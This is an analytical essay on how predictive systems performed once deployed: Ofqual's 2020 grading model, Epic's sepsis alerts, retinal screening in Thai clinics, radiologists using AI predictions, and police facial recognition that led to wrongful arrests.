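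Ofqual compared 11 versions of the procedure by using each to predict 2019 grades from earlier years' data and checking the predictions against the real grades. It had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. This gave the model the correct order of students within each school, which teachers in 2020 would have to judge. Ofqual acknowledges in its interim report that the accuracy figures assume correct rankings. The test may have been too harsh in one respect, because it left out the special arrangements for small groups. Nobody could check the 2020 grades, because there were no exam results to compare them with.

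Ofqual compared versions of its model in four A-level subjects. The version it chose gave the right grade to 65.7% of students in biology, 56.7% in religious studies, 52.9% in drama and 50% in French. The report's *Executive summary* (2020) instead highlighted how many predictions were within one grade of the right one. By that measure, the model was accurate for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants. But this measure counts a B as accurate when the right grade was an A, and a student who needed the A may lose her university place.

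Ofqual also pointed out that ordinary marking is unreliable. The model predicted the exact grade about as often as examiners' marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's. The comparison is reasonable for the size of the errors, but their causes are different. A marking error concerns the student's own work, and she can ask for a review. An error by the model could come from the results of people who had left the school two years earlier.

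Before choosing the model, Ofqual tested whether its errors varied with the sex, ethnicity and deprivation of a school's students, and found only very small effects. It rejected another version that was slightly more accurate in all four A-level subjects, partly because that version's errors varied more with the make-up of the school. In biology, the chosen model was less accurate for schools with weaker past results. According to the report, this did not put those schools at a disadvantage, because the errors were unbiased. That is true on average, but a classmate's overly high grade does not help a student whose own grade is too low.

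Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' proposed grades where a school had few students in a subject, because the statistics were unreliable there. In Latin, 72.4% of schools and colleges had groups small enough for this to apply, compared with 8.3% in psychology. The share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than Ofqual's national prediction in Latin, but only 0.5 points higher in psychology. A student was therefore more likely to keep a teacher's generous grade if few others at her school had chosen the subject.

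Across all subjects, the model cut the share of entries graded A or above from 37.7% under the teachers' grades to about 27.6%. Accounts differ on who lost most. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), briefly summarising other people's reports, says that 40% of students received lower grades than expected and that the procedure disproportionately affected poorer students. *Annex Q* (2020) is by Ofqual, which had the data but also an interest in defending its model. It says that the reductions were similar across socio-economic groups overall, but larger for better-off students at A and A* and larger for poorer students at lower grades.

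Neither account shows how many students lost a grade they would have earned. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, so some of the reductions were probably right. The *Executive summary* accepts that some students would believe they could have done better in an exam, and says "we will never know" whether they could have.

Thousands of students protested in August 2020, and the government withdrew the grades. By then, as Buçinca and colleagues describe, students were hurrying to appeal and secure university places, and universities were struggling with unexpected numbers. According to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students finally received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. That reversed the reductions but brought back the problem Ofqual had tried to solve, since students with generous teachers now did better than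 equally good students with cautious ones.

The test of the A-level grading model hid only part of the problem. It could not show how well teachers would rank their students, but it did show that the model would give half of the students taking French the wrong grade. Ofqual saw that figure and still used the model, under pressure to award grades in time for the start of university.

### Checking a proxy before release

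Both organisations could argue that they had to use a proxy, since health has no single precise measure and even an exam only approximates what a student knows. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The choice was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

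Ofqual had also considered other methods. Lowering every teacher's grades by the same amount would have rewarded the most generous schools. Predicting each student's grade from her earlier exams would have relied on correlations of only 0.57 to 0.71, and Ofqual thought this method would come close to profiling.

Saying that a system relies on a proxy is therefore a weak criticism on its own. A critic also has to show who is harmed by the errors and that a better option was available. The hospital audit shows both. The case against Ofqual is weaker on the second point, because without exams every method would have treated some students unfairly.

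Developers can still check a proxy before release by comparing people with equal scores on a second measure that the software was not trained to predict, as the audit did with chronic conditions and laboratory results. The second measure may have some of the same faults. A doctor has to diagnose a chronic condition before it enters the records, so a count of conditions may miss illness in people like Denise, who seldom see a doctor. In that case the true gap would be larger than the audit found. A second measure is much harder to find for some proxies, such as approval ratings used to stand for the welfare of a chatbot's users.

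A developer can also train the same software on several labels and see whether it selects different people. This requires little new data if the records already contain the other outcomes. The comparison will not show which label is right, but a large change in who gets help is a reason to discuss the choice with doctors and patients before release. Obermeyer and colleagues think similar problems are likely in, for example, hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings or policing software that predicts recorded crime, though they did not audit either.

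For a model like Ofqual's, the 2019 data could show how often strong students at schools with weak records would have received too low a grade. Testers could also swap students who were close together in the 2019 rankings and see how quickly accuracy fell, which would give some idea of how much the model depended on teachers ranking students correctly. A proper test would need a year in which teachers ranked their students before they sat their exams, and Ofqual had no time for that in spring 2020.

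Buçinca and colleagues designed a method to help developers foresee a system's harms before releasing it. The method lists the people a system might affect and the kinds of error it might make, and builds a short fictional scenario for each combination. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the scenarios with possible harms. Across five uses of AI, including loan applications and disease diagnosis, this produced 4,113 examples of possible harms. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed, though some worried about the work of reading so many examples. The study did not test whether the method predicts harms that later happen. The method could prompt a hospital to ask what happens to a patient whose score is too low, but the hospital would still need health records to identify those patients.

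## Clinical systems that met hospital and clinic routines

Software that predicts correctly can still fail to help patients. Someone first has to collect the data, such as a blood result or a photograph of the eye, which the software turns into a score. A nurse or doctor then has to notice the score and act on it, and the patient may have to act too, for example by travelling to a specialist. A test on stored records covers only the software's step, because the data has already been collected and nobody has to respond to the score.

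Suppose 100 hospital patients develop sepsis that no doctor has noticed yet. Blood results for 90 of them reach the record in time, and the software flags 80% of those, or 72 patients. Nurses on a busy ward look into half the alerts, which leaves 36 patients, and doctors start early treatment for three quarters of those, or 27. A developer testing on complete records would correctly report that the software catches 80% of cases. Raising that figure to 90% would get early treatment to about three more patients, while having nurses look into three quarters of the alerts instead of half would get it to 13 or 14 more.

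The other 73 patients are not all worse off because of the software. If their doctors would have noticed the sepsis just as late without it, those patients missed a benefit. If a doctor put off examining a patient because no alert had appeared, the software caused a delay that may or may not have injured the patient. False alerts take up staff time whether or not patients are injured. To show an injury, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the software, but the best-known studies of clinical AI mostly counted errors and alerts.

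### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's sepsis model repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hospitals can have it alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the model's first independent validation, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

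Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the same type of score as the invented bank's 82 in 100. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, so random guessing would score 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documentation and related data gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63.

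The number of alerts a hospital can expect depends on the threshold, so the AUC alone is not enough to predict it. Michigan used a threshold within the range that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients and 33% of those with sepsis (its sensitivity). The table converts these figures into counts per 1,000 admissions.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
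| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 776 | 934 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and most of the 22 flagged patients who had sepsis had already received antibiotics in time. An alert was most likely to make a difference for patients whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly. They made up only 7% of the patients with sepsis, or about five in every 1,000 admissions.

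The two AUCs differ partly because each side defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Billing varies between hospitals and departments, so this is a proxy problem like those in the previous section. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to Medicare's and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

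A later Michigan study measured how much the timing matters. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture. The order goes into the patient's record, and at 12.20 the model's score rises. If a test counts every score during the stay, this one looks like a successful prediction, although the doctor got there first. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes what happened when researchers removed such late scores for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis:

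| Scores included | Patient with sepsis ranked higher |
|---|---|
| All scores during the hospital stay | 87% of the time |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Scores before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The last figure is close to chance. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of the clinicians' suspicion from the data. They needed no live trial for this comparison, because the hospital had already stored the scores and the times of the orders. A developer who knew when doctors order cultures could have made the same comparison on stored records before release. An ordinary test could therefore have included this missing context, unlike a nurse's response to an alert.

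Epic replied that the 2021 study did not account for the tuning hospitals have to do before they use the model. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company also called Michigan's threshold relatively low. Epic said such a threshold suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would do better with a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced the 158 false alerts, but it would not have reduced the 44 missed cases and would probably have added to them. It also could not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Local tuning might have raised the AUC, but a hospital that has to tune a model before it works cannot rely on accuracy figures from somewhere else.

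Accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports worse performance at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A warning would be especially useful for these patients, since their other illnesses can hide the signs of sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and found that the original model caught only 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window.

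### Alerts that staff have to answer

Ward staff have to deal with alerts alongside everything else, and the number of alerts can jump without any change to the software. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of Covid-19. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, so the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study did not check whether the alerts were accurate. Some of the extra ones may have been, but even accurate alerts take up nurses' time.

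Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train it on local records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis: a suspected infection with signs of failing organs. These changes address the main criticisms of the first version, and they seem to have worked. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had just begun using the new version. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

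The new version also performed well when the researchers counted only the scores that came before any sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90.

Even so, most alerts were false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 separate alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a patient for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

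An AUC can hide this burden because researchers often count each hospital stay once. A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes for three days has 288 chances to give a high score, and a single high score before sepsis begins can count as a success. But a nurse has to decide about each alert when it appears. When Wong and colleagues counted each prediction separately over the whole hospital stay, the new version's AUC was 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted each stay once.

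The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and the 2026 study excluded them on the developer's advice. Of every 100 patients with sepsis there, the model would have flagged about 42 (60% of the remaining 70). The excluded 30 were probably easier for doctors to spot because they were so ill on arrival, but a hospital planning its staffing should use the figure for all 100.

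The new accuracy figures may be somewhat too high because staff could see the alerts. An alert may have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The alert could therefore have helped a patient meet the definition, and it would then have counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely.

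The evidence does not establish that either version injured patients. Doctors could still recognise sepsis in the 44 patients whom the first version missed, and the 2026 study was not designed to measure deaths. The studies document a missed benefit and a large amount of extra work. Injury would be more likely if staff treated the absence of an alert as reassurance, or if false alerts led them to ignore a true one. Both are plausible, but the published error rates do not show how often either happened. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

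### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it each year. The country has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Google developed a deep-learning system that grades photographs of the retina so that clinics can identify which patients need a specialist.

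Deep-learning systems had already detected diabetic retinopathy in stored photographs with more than 90% sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared). *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared one algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme. A panel of international specialists settled the correct grades. This was a better test than most because the photographs came from the population the system would serve, but all of them were clear enough to grade.

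A clinic has to care for patients even when their photographs are too poor for the system to grade. Suppose a nurse photographs 100 patients in a room with too much daylight, and 10 of the images are unusable. If the system matches its test score of 90% on the usable images, 81 patients get a correct answer. The nurse has to retake the 10 unusable photographs or refer those patients to a specialist, even if their eyes are healthy. If the images also have to travel over a slow internet connection, the queue grows and some patients may leave before they get a result. Neither the unusable images nor the delays would lower the system's score on gradable images.

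In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to study how Google's system fitted into clinics. They found that several social and environmental factors affected the model's performance and the nurses' work. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Emma Beede says in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* that these factors also affected patients' experience, and that developers should study such systems in clinics before deploying them widely.

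Interviews and observation are good for discovering problems that a developer did not think to test for, but they cannot show how many patients lost sight because of them, or whether patients would have done better under the old arrangements. The Thai fieldwork is therefore evidence of disruption to clinics and patients, but not of how many were injured. Its unflattering findings are more credible because Google's own researchers carried out the work and published it.

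Results were more encouraging in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, in which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients in the national programme. The system graded the photographs and recommended referrals in real time, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, describes this as the system's first integration into the programme for real-time use at the point of care.

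The prospective study enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020, so it had finished enrolment before Beede and colleagues published their findings in April 2020. These dates do not fit well with the idea that Google found the problems in the clinics and then fixed them. The two papers share an author, and their fieldwork may overlap. The team could have made improvements along the way, but the published accuracy figure does not prove that it did. The studies also measured different things, since a system can grade photographs correctly in a clinic where nurses struggle to take them and patients wait too long for the result.

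Unlike the test on stored images, the prospective study had consequences for patients whom the system could not clear, including those with unusable photographs. In the study, 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, were referred because of retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor vision or an ungradable image. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million patients and referred the same share, about 850,000 people a year would need a further examination, or more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist. The estimate is rough, since general eye doctors could see some of these patients and the study's clinics may not have been typical. Still, it shows how an accurate system could move the queue from the screening clinic to the specialist, who provides the treatment that saves patients' sight.

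### Radiologists who saw the model's predictions

People do not simply adopt or ignore a good prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed chest X-rays from past patients. For some cases they saw only the X-ray, and for others they also saw the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI model, or both. Five experienced chest specialists provided the diagnoses that counted as correct.

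The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and the researchers calculated that ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' judgements would have raised this to 0.88. Showing radiologists the predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the model's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the model was not given, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

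Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the model gave the condition a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure, and reduced that of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. In simplified form, it is:

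final odds = (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ × (strength of the AI evidence)ᵇ

An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both her own reading and the AI's evidence, counting only what the AI adds to her reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, less than they gave their own readings. They also treated it as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray.

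Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The AI's score would justify tripling those odds if it were independent evidence, but it reflects the same patch and adds no new information, so her estimate should stay at 20%. Because she is cautious about the AI, she only doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. She gives the score less weight than it would deserve as independent evidence, but she still overestimates the probability of disease.

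The researchers conclude that hospitals would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, unless they can correct these mistakes. That advice depends on the particular model, first published in 2019, and on radiologists who had only brief training with it. The participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, so carelessness is not a good explanation. The experiment is strong evidence of a missed benefit, but it did not measure injuries, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

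*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same research to analyse 140 radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks. The AI helped some radiologists and hurt others, as Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports. Neither experience nor skill without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not solve the problem just by giving the tool to its junior staff.

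Misleading predictions can do more damage when staff show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. They distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% would mean that they could no longer tell the two apart. The experimenters wrote the account and are developing software for this kind of test, so they have an interest in the result. Most participants were students, who may have deferred to the AI more than experienced nurses would.

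Staff may respond differently to an AI tool the longer they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have begun checking it less carefully, and the rejection rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

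The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patient mortality did not change. Mortality is better evidence of how patients fared than an accuracy score, and the unchanged rate is evidence against a large increase in fatal errors. It would not reveal non-fatal errors, such as giving patients blood thinners for clots they did not have.

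## Facial recognition in police investigations

Police use facial recognition much as hospitals use a sepsis score, with people deciding how to act on the software's suggestion. In a one-to-many search, a detective runs a picture of an unknown culprit, often a still from a security camera, against a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores every photo in the database by how closely it resembles the detective's picture, called the probe.

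An agency can set a threshold for these scores, so that the software returns only photos that score above it and sometimes returns none. Or it can set no threshold and have a person review a ranked list of candidates. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, associates the ranked list with investigations. Such a list always has somebody at the top, even when the culprit's photo is not in the database.

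### What NIST's tests measure

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, using photos the developers have not seen. It reports two main kinds of error. A miss occurs when the algorithm fails to find someone who is in the database. A false positive occurs when NIST searches for someone who is not in the database and the algorithm returns someone else with a similarity score above the threshold.

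The best algorithms rarely miss the right person. In 2023, one from Idemia found the right person 99.88% of the time in NIST's mugshot test, which searches a database of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an NEC algorithm was among the leaders in July 2024, with a miss rate of 0.15%. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest algorithm ranked first in every mugshot test and that it had cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 in tests on visa and border photos. The announcement gives no error rates, but the best algorithms probably miss fewer people now than in 2024.

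Many of the photos in NIST's facial recognition tests come from official settings. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's account of the tests, lists searches with mugshots, webcam pictures, side views, and photos taken at borders and kiosks. NIST separately tests video of people who are not posing for the camera.

Modern algorithms can also match some poor photos. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people, and recent algorithms ranked it first when he searched with a photo taken in shadow and with another in full profile. He says that a search with a leading algorithm will always succeed if the database holds a recent enough photo of the person and the search photo is unaltered and reasonably clear, with exceptions such as twins. A detective's blurred still may not be clear enough, and the detective usually can't know whether the culprit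 is in the database.

### How many innocent people a search can return

The false-match rate is the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold. A rate of one in a million is low enough to unlock a phone securely, because a thief presents only one face for comparison. A police search makes millions of comparisons. If the database holds N photos of innocent people and the false-match rate is f, the expected number of false matches is N × f.

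| Photos of innocent people | False-match rate | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 in 1 million | 12 |
| 49 million | 1 in 1 million | 49 |
| 12 million | 1 in 100,000 | 120 |
| 12 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.12 |

The third row shows what could happen with a blurred probe, since Grother reports that very low resolution can produce high scores for the wrong people. The last row uses a stricter threshold, and the chance of at least one false match, 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, is about 11%. A stricter threshold also makes the software miss more culprits, especially when the probe is poor.

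Some photos are more likely than others to match falsely, but the calculation treats them all the same. Grother reports that one algorithm, comparing men aged 20 to 35 at a fixed threshold, falsely matched pairs born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Other algorithms may have smaller gaps, and IDEMIA Public Security says its own is in the top tier for fairness.

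A ranked list also puts an innocent person first whenever the culprit is not in the database, however low the algorithm's miss rate. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in 600 of them. The algorithm ranks him first in 99% of those, or 594. In the other 406 searches the person ranked first is innocent, and in 400 of these the culprit was not in the database. Raising the algorithm's success rate from 99% to 99.9% would reduce the 406 only to about 401.

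Two accuracy figures for facial recognition can look contradictory and both be right. *About Face* (2021) contrasts the 0.2% failure rate that NIST announced in 2018 with a 2019 report on a tool used by London's Metropolitan Police, which found that 81% of the suspects the tool flagged were the wrong people. NIST's figure measures how often algorithms failed in its tests, while the London figure measures how often a flag was wrong.

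### Examiners and witnesses

An examiner has to pick the culprit from the list of candidates or decide that he isn't there. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, cite 2015 work by David White and colleagues in which professional examiners got about 70% of these decisions right when the person was on the list. They also cite research by Eden Clothier and colleagues suggesting that better algorithms make this job harder, because the wrong candidates look more like the culprit.

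Examiners may also see the software's scores or a candidate's criminal record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people recruited online to compare a culprit's picture with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the top score as the most similar to the culprit's, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score, but they were no more likely to name that man as the culprit.

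In the other task, the researchers randomly assigned a biographical detail to each face. Of the 84 people who named someone, 51.2% chose the man with supposed convictions for similar crimes, and 26.2% chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the crime. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a criminal record biases people's choices than that a machine's score does. Only 21 of the 149 participants passed the attention check, and none was a trained examiner. The two tasks also used faces of different races, which makes them hard to compare.

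Other experiments do show automation bias in decisions about pairs of faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs already labelled, for example, "same person" or "different people". In all three experiments, accuracy fell when the label was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment of this kind, in which a fictitious algorithm was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People followed its labels even when told to ignore them.

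Human review is a weak safeguard whether people trust a system too much or too little. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people working with a simulated system did worse than the system alone, because they often overturned its correct decisions and failed to catch its errors.

If the examiner nominates someone, police may show a witness that person's photo alongside photos of five "fillers", who are people known to be innocent. The software chose the suspect because he resembles the culprit, and the witness is looking for the same resemblance, so the witness's choice is not an independent check. A detective who counts the match and the witness's choice as separate pieces of evidence is making the same kind of mistake as the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

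Argueta and colleagues measured how much database size matters. They had 104 students study pictures of a "culprit" and then view a lineup of six photos, one at a time. Each lineup contained either the culprit or the most similar innocent person that an algorithm had found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photos.

| Suspect in the lineup | Witnesses who picked the suspect |
|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% |
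| Closest lookalike from 500 photos | 8.2% |
| Closest lookalike from 5,000 photos | 8.7% |
| Closest lookalike from 24,000 photos | 20.2% |

If 100 lineups contained the culprit and another 100 contained innocent lookalikes from the largest database, witnesses would pick about 55 culprits and 20 lookalikes. More than a quarter of the suspects they picked would be innocent, compared with about 13% if the lookalikes came from the smallest database.

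Real databases are far larger than 24,000 photos, so the effect may be worse in practice. But unlike most witnesses, the students had studied the faces for several minutes, and the experiment used only eight culprits, all Black men. The paper also claims that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker, because confidence was not clearly higher with the largest database than with the smallest, and the confidence averages include witnesses who picked a filler.

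### Robert Williams

In 2018 a security camera recorded a theft at a Shinola watch store in Detroit. The Michigan State Police compared a grainy still from the video with about 49 million photos, and the software returned 243 candidates. According to Argueta and colleagues, the examiner chose the ninth, an outdated driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup, and a witness picked it. Fox News reports that the police arrested Williams in 2020 on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters.

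Prosecutors later dropped the case, and Williams sued the city in April 2021. The ACLU, which represented him, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of his warrant application. It also says the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it. The ACLU is not a neutral source, but the city agreed to rules that address both problems.

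Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000. WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition* lists the main rules. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a lineup that directly follows one. They also need other evidence before putting a matched person in a lineup. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* adds that the city must train officers and audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

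The restriction on lineups matters because a witness had also picked Williams, so a ban on arrests from a match alone would not have protected him. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls a lineup based only on a match "rigged" and says that one preceded each known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit. Porcha Woodruff was also wrongly arrested, for a carjacking that took place when she was eight months pregnant. The victim picked out an old photo of her, although his description of the culprit had not mentioned a pregnancy. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 requires evidence beyond a match before a lineup.

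### Later arrests, and how many there are

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She spent nearly six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. Her complaint, filed in September 2026, alleges that a Fargo detective relied on a facial recognition match from Clearview AI without checking it, and that she had never been to North Dakota. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that she lost her home, car and belongings while in jail. No court has ruled on these allegations, but in March 2026 the city acknowledged errors in the investigation.

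According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on Fox News, the complaint alleges that police ran the photo from a fake identity card through facial recognition, not the surveillance footage. A forged card may not show the face of the person using it, in which case even a perfect match will lead police to the wrong person.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to continue. The judge said that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", but did not decide whether this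 arrest was based on one.

By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project had counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. Most of the people wrongly identified have been Black. The count leaves out cases that never became public. An ACLU lawyer says that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, which can keep suspects from learning that a false match led to their arrest.

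Nobody can turn the count into a rate either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that nobody systematically records how many facial recognition searches state and local police run. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 between 2018 and April 2023, but state and local police do most of this work. Even a complete record of searches would not be enough, because many searches lead to no arrest.

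### Procedure or evaluation

Police policies and vendors' disclaimers often describe a match as a lead that officers must check. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) defends this view and argues that people who blame the software for wrongful arrests misunderstand how police are meant to use it. On this view, NIST tested the right thing, and the detectives who skipped the rest of the investigation are at fault.

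The Lipps case supports this defence. According to her complaint, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If that is true, two departments received the same output and only one acted on it, so testing the software alone could not have predicted the difference.

But calling a match "only a lead" assumes that officers will treat it as one, and that assumption also needs testing. Florence's policy already treated matches as leads, according to Osorio's complaint, and so did the policies of West Fargo and the state of North Dakota. In 2023, a Reno officer arrested a man because a casino's software had matched him to someone the casino had banned, although the man was carrying valid identification in another name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the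 officer later testified that the match had needed corroboration and that there was none. Training is often missing too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training.

Some detectives may believe they have checked a facial recognition match once a witness identifies the same person, and may not know how little the identification adds. In the Williams case, the lack of a wider test did the most damage at this step.

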